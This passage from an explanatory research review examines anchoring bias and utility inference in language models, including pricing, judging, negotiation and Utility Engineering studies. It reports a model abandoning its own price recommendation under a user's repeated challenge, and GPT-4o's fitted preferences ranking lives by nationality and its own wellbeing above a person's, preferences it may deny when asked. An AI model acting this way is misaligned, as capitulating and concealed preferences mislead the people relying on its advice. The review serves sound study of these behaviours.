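If the gap stays close to its control value, the selected connections account for most of the effect. Within each model, about two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for low and high anchors. Connections identified using one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. Each model therefore seems to use largely the same connections for low and high anchors.

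The route was less stable across post-training. In the base Qwen model with low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections preserved about 92 percent of the change in the gap when the researchers selected them using the base model itself, but 29 percent when they selected them using the instruction-tuned version. A repair that works on one version may therefore fail on another.

These results show that an anchor changes how the model scores the possible answers, not just the wording of its reply. They can't settle whether the effect is a bias, because a model using a number sensibly would also need some route from the prompt to the answer. Comparing the circuits that process a random number with those that process a reliable one would be more informative. The four models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not apply to much larger systems.

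### One effect and 2,430 ways to test it

Conclusions about anchoring also depend on how researchers set up the test. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which produced 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment.

The indices ranged from clearly negative to above 1. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from anchors. She could also search for a combination that gave a consistent result across three different models, then present that consistency as a robustness check. This kind of search is much easier than with human subjects, because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies.

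Part of the spread may come from the same difference between known and unknown quantities that appeared in PsyAgentBench. The exercise, which Vaccaro calls illustrative, varied the model and the question, among other things. If models ignore anchors when they can recall an answer and follow them when they can't, different combinations of model and question should give very different indices. The spread does not mean that anchoring in models is just noise.

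Results also depend on study design choices that have less to do with what the model can recall, such as the number of options. When Owusu and colleagues offered two options instead of nine, the share of questions on which the instruction-tuned Qwen model moved toward both anchors fell from 66 percent to 2 percent, so a study with only two options would have found almost no sign of the usual pattern.

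One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Jhang preregistered the main comparison of random and reliable sources, and set rules for dropping tests that a preliminary round showed to be uninformative. After checking for questions whose answers the models already knew, Jhang applied those rules and dropped the planned anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests went ahead for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B, and the index was not significantly above zero with random numbers.

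### When do models anchor?

More capable models may be less susceptible to anchoring on questions of fact. Jhang cites a comparison of 11 models that found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. But in research first released in 2024, Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models of the time, even when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor.

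The newer results make it likely that strong current models barely move toward a random number when they can recall the answer. This could reflect better knowledge more than better judgement, since a model that has memorised more facts guesses less often. Small models do move toward numbers that the prompt describes as random, though some move much more than others. When a large model has only the anchor to go on, its answer can follow the anchor almost completely, which may be reasonable if the prompt gives no sign that the number is irrelevant.

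Bose's experiment with gpt-oss-120B asked only about known facts and invented quantities. People usually have a rough idea of the answer but no exact figure, and the experiment did not test that case. Bose suggests that the model lacks the human habit of relying partly on its own knowledge and partly on the anchor, but the experiment could not have detected that habit. A better test would use questions on which the model is partly informed, with prompts that state plainly that the number was chosen by chance.

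## Do anchors move the prices language models put on things?

There is no correct price to compare a model's valuation with, so if it values a keyboard at $40 after one prompt and $60 after another, we have to look at what changed between the prompts. A consultant's recommendation or a description of the buyer might be a reason to change the price, but a randomly generated number is not. Most studies of model prices have changed something that could be informative. Few have checked whether the prices of several goods stayed in order or in proportion, which is the other half of coherent arbitrariness.

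### Social security numbers for models

*A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wadi and Fredette, 2025) reports the closest test to the first 2003 experiment. Wadi and Fredette told 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that their social security numbers ended in 95 or 15. They asked whether the model would buy a product for that many dollars, and then asked for the model's willingness to pay (WTP). Control prompts contained no number. The six products were Amazon bestsellers, including coffee pods, paper towels, a docking station and a weighted vest, with an average list price of about $55.

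Wadi and Fredette report that the prompts they designed to induce bias had a significant effect. The digits in the prompt carry no information about the docking station being priced, so a shift toward them is hard to justify. But the prompt closely follows a famous experiment, so some of the shift could come from the models having seen that experiment in training.

None of the study's five hypotheses concerns the order of the products or the ratios between their prices. The data could be used to check both for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because an overloaded server cut its data collection short. But a preserved order would mean little for products this different. Without an anchor, nearly all the models' prices fell within the range on Amazon, and any model that can roughly estimate market prices will price a docking station above paper towels. Two similar products, or two sizes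 of one product, would make a harder test.

Wadi and Fredette asked each question 100 times, because a single answer can be a fluke. But for several products, the two Llama 4 models gave the same control price every time, so asking 100 times provided no more information than asking once. Repeating a question also doesn't show how a model would respond to a different wording.

### When the number comes from an adviser

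In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, a manuscript submitted to *Management Science*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested anchors that could be relevant to the price. They asked two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The prompt listed production costs, a target profit margin and competitors' prices. With no further information, the median recommendation was $65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $58 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

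Other prompts added one sentence saying that someone had suggested a particular price. The source was an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, another language model or "a previous analysis". The researchers ran each combination 300 times. The table shows how far the average price moved across all the sources.

| Suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
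| $10 (below the cost of production) | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| About 55% below the model's median | −$4.35 | −$8.30 |
| About 20% below | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| The model's median | +$0.49 | +$3.55 |
| About 20% above | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| About 55% above | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

The anchoring index is 0.45 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini when the suggestions are about 20 percent below and above the median, and it falls to 0.14 and 0.41 when they are about 55 percent away. Both models therefore gave less weight to suggestions that were harder to justify, as a sensible adviser would.

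Claude Haiku 4.5's price also depended on the source of the suggestion. When the suggestion was about 20 percent below its median, the model lowered its price by an average of $2.66 if the number came from an intern and $7.92 if it came from McKinsey. GPT-5.4 Mini, by contrast, raised its price by about $11 in response to a suggestion 20 percent above its median, regardless of the source.

In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini's average price rose from about $57 to $63 when an intern suggested $58. A pull toward $58 can't explain this, because the price ended up further from $58 than it started. Apparently the mere mention of an intern's opinion changed the price, so a test of anchoring needs a control prompt that differs only in the number.

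The researchers also made the costs in the prompt vaguer or left out some of the financial details. Someone who knows less should rely more on advice, but the average shifts changed by about $2 at most. These changes may not have made the models much less certain, because the prices they gave without a suggestion hardly changed either.

None of the suggestions came from a random source, so the experiment can't show how these models respond to an obviously meaningless number. It also involved only a single T-shirt, so it can't show whether suggestions change the order or relative prices of different goods.

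### Haggling

A seller's opening offer in a negotiation is informative too, since it gives the buyer some idea of what the seller hopes to get. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace. The researchers gave both sides target prices and, in one condition, also instructed the seller to open above its target.

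A higher opening price from the seller raised the average agreed price with all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). Takenami and colleagues report a score based on the buyer's and seller's target prices. Converted into money, the increase was 26 to 44 percent of the gap between those targets. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750.

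Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the increase to between 15 and 31 percent of the gap. Among reasoning models, QwQ lost less to a high opening offer than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, but OpenAI's o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o unless the prompt included a warning. Takenami and colleagues' general conclusion that reasoning protects against anchoring is therefore a little too strong.

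It is unclear whether any of these buyers came to value the goods more. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) also found that final prices rose with opening offers when GPT-4 played both sides, and that the players tended to split the difference. If two bargainers always split the difference, a seller who opens $20 higher gets $10 more even if the buyer's valuation never changes, so negotiated prices are weak evidence about valuations. Neither study checked whether the prices of different goods stayed in order or in proportion.

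### An earlier score

Companies often use language models as judges to grade text written by other models. If the prompt includes a score from an earlier round, that score may influence the new one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this by having eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn these scores at random from between 0 and 3.99, but nothing in the prompts indicated this.

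The note lowered the average rating for all eight models, though one model's drop was too small to distinguish from zero. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the drop for GPT-4.1 was 0.41. If a rating of 4 is the threshold for accepting a text, the note reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate by 22 percentage points.

A low earlier score normally suggests that a text has problems, so lowering the rating could be reasonable. It also isn't clear that the ratings moved toward the earlier score. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's rating began with a 5 about 93 percent of the time without the note and almost never with it. An earlier score of 3.9 had nearly the same effect on that first digit as a score of 1.0.

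On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27 points. A warning to disregard the note reduced this effect to almost zero, but the note still lowered the average rating by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Comparing only the average ratings with and without the note would therefore have suggested that the warning did nothing.

Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test whether the texts kept their order, but the average drop was 0.05 points for code reviews and 0.34 for factual answers. If a code review and a factual answer were equally good and both carried such a note, the code review would score about 0.3 points higher.

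### Hotel rooms for different guests

Researchers can work out prices from a model's choices instead of asking for them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 pairs of hotel rooms and told them to choose one room from each pair for a user. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in features such as the view, access to a club with breakfast and cocktails, and whether the guest could cancel.

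A statistical model then gave each feature, and the price, a weight according to how much it affected the choices. WTP for a feature is its weight divided by the weight of HK$1. For example, if club access adds 2 points to a room's score and every extra HK$100 takes away 0.5 points, club access is worth HK$400.

Some prompts described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. This greatly increased WTP:

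| Model | Club access, no user description | Club access, business traveller | Club ÷ cancellation, no user description | Club ÷ cancellation, business traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,874 | HK$9,746 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | HK$1,349 | HK$12,730 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$849 | HK$92,562 | 1.9 | 8.0 |

We shouldn't take the figure of HK$92,562 literally. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so no choice could have shown that the club was worth that much. The figure is so large because price hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices for the business traveller, and calculating it meant dividing by a price weight close to zero.

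The ratios in the last two columns avoid this problem because the weight on price cancels out when we divide one WTP by another. If the description had only made price matter less, the ratios would have stayed the same. Instead, club access became much more valuable relative to free cancellation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, free cancellation fell from second place to last among the five yes-or-no features.

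The order and ratios did change here, but understandably, since someone whose company pays has less to lose from a booking she can't cancel. The user's past choices are informative in the same way. When the prompt included three past choices and the user had picked the more expensive room each time, WTP for club access rose by a factor of 6.4 to 10. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room.

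Other changes to the prompt affected some valuations, though they should not have. Paraphrasing it had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuations, more on GPT-4o's and the most on Llama 3.3 70B's, some of which became negative. Swapping the positions of the two rooms in each pair changed GPT-4o's WTP for a harbour view from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama 3.3 70B's from HK$511 to HK$193. Some of this is noise in the estimates, since GPT-4o's HK$116 was not significantly different from zero. Club access remained the most valuable feature for all three models whichever room came first.

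Changing the currency is a partial test of whether the size of the numbers matters. Reusens and colleagues gave the prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars, which made the numbers about eight times smaller. Most valuations were similar after conversion, with a few exceptions.

Models valued a feature more when its description was longer, but it is harder to say whether they should have. Removing the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value they put on club access, and part of that drop makes sense because breakfast is worth something. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

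*PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make bookings, also found that the format of the prompt changes WTP in dollars. The ranking of six models by WTP mostly held, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each new format and the original (1 would mean an identical order). This shows that some models consistently pay more than others, but not that each model ranks different goods in the same order across formats.

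### One necklace, four photographs

In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) tested whether context affects price estimates when it contains no number. She photographed a $2.43 necklace in four settings: with formal clothes against a wood-panelled wall, at a party, with casual clothes in a recycling yard, and lying flat with nobody in the picture. Four recent models estimated its price in separate sessions, about ten for each photograph.

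The formal photograph led to estimates 1.9 to 3.3 times as high as the flat one. Estimates for the formal photograph were also higher than for the recycling yard one, by a factor of 3.6 for Kimi K3, 3.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 1.3 for GPT-5.6. The difference for Grok 4.5 was not significant. GPT-5.6's average estimate was higher for the party photograph ($129) than for the formal one ($61), so smarter clothes did not always mean a higher price.

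The effect also appeared when Lee described the clothes and setting in words instead of showing photographs. In all six models she tested this way, the formal description led to prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high as the recycling yard description did. The two descriptions also used different words for the earrings, which may have contributed to the difference.

A tailored blazer is real but weak evidence of what the wearer's jewellery cost. Using that evidence is harder to defend when the prompt says to disregard clothing and setting. With that instruction, the ratio of Claude Fable 5's price for the necklace in the formal photograph to its price in the recycling yard fell from 3.3 to 2.6, and the other models' ratios didn't reliably change. Lee compared prices for only one necklace, so the study can't show whether a formal setting would raise the prices of cheap and expensive necklaces by the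 same proportion.

### Does a model keep to its first price?

In the 2003 noise experiments, people's first prices influenced their later ones. A model could show the same pattern only within a conversation, where its earlier answers remain in the text it reads.

Lee ran some sessions in which a model priced two photographs of the necklace in the same conversation. Claude Fable 5's price for the formal photograph was 1.5 times its price for the recycling yard photograph, compared with 3.3 times in separate sessions. For GPT-5.6, the ratio fell from 1.3 to 1.1. We would expect this if a model uses its first price as a reference for the second.

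Recognition could also explain the smaller gaps, because a model that notices it is looking at the same necklace should give the same price. But in 24 sessions, Claude Fable 5 never said yes when Lee asked it afterwards whether the two necklaces were the same. Lee draws no conclusion from the smaller gaps, because few sessions used each order of the photographs.

Models can also easily abandon their first price. In a different part of the T-shirt experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef let the model recommend a price, then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added that an intern, McKinsey or another source had suggested a different one. When the suggestion was within about 20 percent of the model's usual price, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to exactly that number at least 97 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini did so between 26 and 66 percent of the time.

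Claude Haiku 4.5 switched even to a price of $160 in 13 percent of conversations after one challenge and in 83 percent after up to five. GPT-5.4 Mini never switched to $160, and neither model accepted $1,000. In one conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium basic T-shirt. When the user said that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160, saying that the shirt belonged among luxury basics.

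This looks more like giving in than like anchoring. An anchor usually pulls an answer part of the way toward it, but when the suggested price was far from Claude Haiku 4.5's original answer, the model mostly either adopted the suggestion exactly or stayed within $2 of that answer. The follow-up always repeated the suggested price, so the experiment can't show what "Are you sure?" would have done alone.

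Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe earlier research with similarly mixed results. In 2025 Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that models were overconfident in their initial choices and resisted changing them, but gave too much weight to contrary advice. In 2026 Ben Natan and Tsur found that models were more likely to side with a user whose view came last in the conversation. These results suggest to me that models tend to stay near a first answer until someone objects to it, but nobody has tested this with prices and random anchors.

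### A test that could separate imprinting from anchoring

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that ran the whole 2003 design on a language model. Such a test would combine a plainly random anchor, a good that comes in several sizes, and a later anchor in the opposite direction. It could work like this:

1. Choose several goods without a familiar market price, each in three sizes. One could be the payment a user should ask for to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of an unpleasant noise.
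2. State that an unrelated random-number generator produced the number 10 or 50. Ask whether that many dollars would be acceptable, and then ask for a price. Control prompts leave out the number or attribute it to a knowledgeable source.
3. In fresh contexts, ask about one size at a time.
4. In a single conversation, ask about all three sizes, introduce the opposite anchor, and ask about a similar good. Half of the conversations start with the low anchor and half with the high one. Within each half, some start with the smallest size and others with the largest or the middle one.

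Suppose a model would price the three sizes at $15, $30 and $45 without an anchor. If it has fixed values, the random number changes nothing. Under simple anchoring, suppose each price moves a quarter of the way toward the latest number. Under imprinting, the first price moves in the same way, but later prices follow the first one. For the middle size, when the model prices it first, the predictions are:

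| | $10 anchor first | $50 anchor first | $10 first, then $50 | $50 first, then $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Simple anchoring | $25 | $35 | $35 | $25 |
| Imprinting | $25 | $35 | $25 | $35 |

The first two columns also apply to fresh contexts, where every price is a first price. Fresh contexts can therefore show whether a random number affects prices, but they can't separate simple anchoring from imprinting. They are still useful for studying order, because a model that can't see its earlier answers can't use them to make its prices rise sensibly with size.

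The results might also fall between these predictions. After seeing both anchors, a model that weighted them equally would price the middle size at $30, whichever came first. The prices people gave for three noises in 2003 fell somewhere between equal weighting and pure imprinting.

The order of the sizes provides another test. After the $50 anchor, a model that starts with the smallest size would set an asking price of $23.75. If it then keeps its prices in proportion to size, its price for the middle size would be $47.50. A model that starts with the largest size would set an asking price of $46.25, and then about $31 for the middle size. Under fixed values or simple anchoring, the order would not change the middle size's price.

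The ratios between prices are less decisive. Under simple anchoring, the three prices would be $13.75, $25 and $36.25 after the low anchor, and $23.75, $35 and $46.25 after the high one. The prices stay in the same order, but the largest size costs 2.6 times as much as the smallest after the low anchor and only 1.9 times as much after the high one. If the anchor instead changed all the prices by the same percentage, the ratios would stay the same without any imprinting. Stable ratios would therefore show that the valuations were coherent, but not whether imprinting made them so.

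With a model, unlike with a person, researchers can also edit the record of the conversation. They could replace the model's first price with one it never gave, or delete the anchor and keep the price. If later prices follow the altered first price, they depend on that price and not just on the anchor still in the text.

Researchers should present the second anchor as neutrally as the first, because a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make the test measure how readily a model gives in. They should also vary the wording. Vaccaro presented anchors in a comparison question, within the surrounding text or as an incidental mention, and a full test could include all three. Researchers should choose the wordings and goods before collecting data, and base their margins of error on how much the results differ across those wordings and goods. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with their 20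 texts, because thousands of repeated answers about the same text are little evidence of how a model would rate a new one.

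## How are utilities inferred from a language model's choices?

Choosing between two outcomes doesn't require a dollar scale, so there are no prices for an anchor to inflate. Choices can also show how far apart two outcomes are in a model's ranking. If a model picks one outcome over another every time, the two are probably further apart than two outcomes it picks equally often. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Utility Engineering* to calculate utilities for hundreds of outcomes in 23 language models. They conclude that large models have coherent value systems. In their most striking example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

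### Twenty answers per pair

The researchers began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were gifts or chores for the model, such as receiving a kayak or spending three hours making an infographic. Others were events in the world, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They collected choices as follows:

1. A prompt presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".
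2. The model answered ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with the order reversed.
3. The researchers recorded the share of the 20 answers that went to each outcome.

Each query used a fresh context.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7 percent. They started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and calculated provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons. This saves effort because asking a model to choose between outcomes far apart in utility, such as $500,000 and an asteroid impact, adds little information.

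### From frequencies to scores

To turn the frequencies into utilities, the researchers used a random utility model, in which each choice compares hidden scores plus noise. Their version goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome x an average score μx and a spread σx. On every query, each outcome's score is a fresh draw from a bell curve with that average and spread, and the outcome with the higher score wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

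P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

Suppose a kayak has an average score of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while a coffee mug has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The gap between the averages is 0.8, and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The model should therefore choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79 percent. If both spreads were twice as large, the probability would fall to Φ(0.4), or about 66 percent.

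In practice, the researchers work backward from the model's choices. They record, for example, that a model chose the kayak in 16 of 20 answers, and a computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. A single pair can't determine the average and spread of both its outcomes, but each outcome appears in about 36 pairs on average. Altogether, the computer fits 1,000 numbers to 8,965 observed frequencies.

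The fitted scores also predict choices that the researchers left out of the calculation. Suppose translating legal documents for three hours has an average score of −0.3 and a spread of 0.6. The scores predict that the model will choose the mug over this chore 69 percent of the time and the kayak over the chore 94 percent of the time, even if the fit never used the kayak pair. Held-out accuracy is the share of such unused pairs for which the scores correctly predict which outcome the model chooses more often.

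### Larger models, fewer contradictions

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores were more decisive and had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a utility function fit their choices better.

Decisiveness is the share of a model's answers that goes to its more frequent choice, averaged over all pairs. In the version of their paper that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, GPT-4o averaged 90.3 percent. A simulated model that answered at random averaged 58.7 percent, which is above 50 because 20 random answers to a pair rarely split evenly. The researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with complete preferences can still be indifferent between many options.

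A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a coin toss settled each comparison, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. The researchers report that the rate fell below 1 percent in the largest models. But they give a higher figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5 percent if the logarithm is base 10 and 20 percent if it is natural.

The 500 outcomes had little in common, yet one list of scores predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for the random simulation. The researchers picked the held-out pairs at random, so many were probably easy, such as a large gift against a disaster, but random answers could not have produced this result.

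The researchers also used gambles to test the gaps between the scores. In the example above, an even chance of the kayak or the chore should have a utility halfway between 1.0 and −0.3, which is 0.35. Because this is slightly higher than the mug's 0.2, the model should choose the gamble over the mug a little more than half the time. Models with higher MMLU scores came closer to this rule, including when the prompt didn't state the probabilities, as with the winner of a future election. This is some evidence that the gaps between the utility scores are meaningful, at least in larger models.

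### Ten lives for one

An exchange rate is how much of one good is equal in value to a given amount of another. To calculate exchange rates between human lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries were saved from terminal illness. They first gave each outcome its own score, as before. They then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

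Here N is the number of people saved, a measures how strongly utility responds to that number, and b sets the height of the country's curve. With a logarithmic curve, saving 200 people instead of 100 adds as much utility as saving two instead of one. In a similar experiment on the wellbeing of named individuals, the researchers left out anyone whose scores did not fit such a curve closely.

Setting two countries' curves equal gives the number of people in country i whose rescue matches the rescue of Nj people in country j:

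Ni = exp((aj × ln(Nj) + bj − bi) / ai).

For GPT-4o, this method put the value of American lives well below that of Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also gave an exchange rate of roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. In the experiment on individuals, GPT-4o's own wellbeing was valued above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly.

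These rates look so extreme partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then matches exp(2.3), or about ten, American lives. With a combined spread of 1, the model would choose one Japanese person over one American 99 percent of the time. If a is instead 0.2 for both countries and the difference in b is 0.46, the exchange rate is still exp(0.46 / 0.2), or about ten, but with the same spread the model would choose the Japanese person only 68 percent of the time.

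A rate of ten to one can therefore come from either a very firm preference or a mild one in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved. To tell which, we would need the slopes and spreads as well as the rate.

The exchange rate may vary with the number of lives. If a is 1 for one country and 0.8 for another, with the same b, then one life in the first country matches one in the second, but 100 lives in the first match 316 in the second.

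The prompt asked GPT-4o which state of the world it preferred, not whom it would rescue, so "willing to trade" also describes a decision it was never asked to make. The fitted curves show that nationality affected its answers, which is worrying enough in a system that people ask for advice, but this doesn't establish that it would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person.

### Newer models and a stricter test

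The newest models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024, but later ones give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted it separately for each of four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policies.

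Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4 percent across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, and ranged from 88.9 to 100 percent. It was highest for religions, at 98.6 percent, and lowest for policies, at 92.1 percent. Some of the accuracy on lives may come from a simple rule that saving more is better. Policies offer no such shortcut, so the result for them is the more impressive one. (Offering these models outcomes they ranked highly did not make them write better, so a good fit to choices need not predict other behaviour.)

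Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for an underlying order more strictly. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and presented each in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. They did not need repeated samples, because they read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They then applied three tests to each set:

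| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking agrees with the more probable answer to every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| High certainty | One ranking agrees with every pair, each with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| General random utility | Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The third test allows a model to use a different ranking each time it answers, provided that each ranking is transitive. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, then every ranking it uses must also rank x worse than z. If it judges x worse than z only half the time, it passes the weak test but fails this one.

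Thurstone's model always satisfies both the weak test and the general one, so at most 13 of the 60 sets could have come exactly from it. The other two studies could still find high accuracy, because held-out accuracy measures only whether the more frequent answer was predicted. If Thurstone's model predicts that the language model will choose an outcome 51 percent of the time, the prediction counts as correct even if the language model chose that outcome every time.

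The 60 percent pass rate on the weak test is clear evidence of some structure, because random answers would pass only about once in 400 sets. There are 2,097,152 ways to settle the 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking of the seven principles. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty test in 6.

But the structure could partly come from the position of the options. If the options in every pair were presented in the order of one fixed list of principles, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. This nearly happened with Grok on one set, where physical care fell from first place to sixth when the researchers reversed the order. Across all the models, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

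When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The agreement between models may also reflect the examples, because human raters had judged the physical care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every set.

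Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders, so their method could have a similar problem. Suppose a model always chooses x over y when x comes first, but only 10 percent of the time when x comes second. The average is 55 percent, which puts x above y. Thurstone's model would at least give them similar scores, while a ranking alone would hide how close they were. The averaging in *Utility Engineering* is also more limited, since it combines answers about the same two outcomes and not about different examples of a principle.

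### What the scores can't tell us

Adding 5 to every average score doesn't change the predicted choices, because the gaps between the averages stay the same. Doubling every average and every spread doesn't change the predicted choices either. The zero and the unit are therefore again conventions. A score of −0.3 for translating documents means only that the model ranks the task below outcomes with higher scores, not that it regards the task as bad. For the same reason, if a kayak scores higher for one model than for another, we can't conclude that the first model values kayaks more.

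The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities depend on the assumed noise. Bradley and Terry's model, the other common random utility model, uses a slightly different curve from Thurstone's. If all outcomes have the same spread, Thurstone's curve makes the gap behind a 99–1 split about 9 times as large as the gap behind a 60–40 split, while Bradley and Terry's makes it about 11 times as large. When a language model gives the same answer all 20 times, the data for that pair show only that the gap is large, so its size has to be estimated from comparisons with other outcomes.

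The scores also depend on the starting point a model assumes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify one, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might give a low score to the news that it has been. The same problem could affect exchange rates between lives. News that 100 people have recovered from a terminal illness also implies that 100 people had one, which a model may treat as less likely in some countries than in others.

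The held-out pairs use the same question format as the pairs in the fit, so high accuracy shows that one list of scores predicts a model's answers to that kind of question. If the wording pushed all the answers in one direction, it would affect both groups of pairs, and accuracy would stay high. Detecting such a shift requires tests that change the question or add new comparisons.

### When the model has to choose

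In an online forum discussion of *Utility Engineering*, one reader objected to the forced choice. A person might think the question makes no sense, or might prefer to do nothing, but pick an option because the instructions require it. Her answer would then have little to do with what she would choose in real life, and the same could be true of a language model. Another reader replied that meaningless answers would not have been so consistent. The first reader accepted that the answers might be consistent within this narrow set-up, but doubted that they would be consistent outside it.

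Mazeika and colleagues respond that forced choices are common in behavioural economics and that random utility models can represent indifference. An indifferent language model might choose at random or always answer "A". In either case, averaging over both orders of the options gives about a 50–50 split, and the fit assigns the two outcomes similar scores.

In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, but when the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. The order of the options therefore determined its answer only when they were close in value. Across many models, utilities fitted the choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

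This is a good reply to the claim that a preference for "A" makes all the answers meaningless. The better fit is weaker evidence that models use "A" to express indifference, because averaging would remove a position bias whatever caused it. The reply also doesn't address the possibility that a model would reject the question if it could. An even split might mean that the options are equally good, or that the model has no settled way to compare them, like someone who can't say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda.

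The car example leaves both possibilities open. GPT-4o has a range of prices, somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, in which the order of the options determines its answer. This resembles the range of acceptable prices that Ariely and colleagues attribute to a student valuing wine. Testing smaller price changes would show how wide GPT-4o's range is. If GPT-4o is indifferent at exactly $3,000, it should take the car at $2,900 and the money at $3,100. If it has no settled price for the car, it should keep answering "A" at both prices.

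## Does one utility function fit a model's answers when the question changes?

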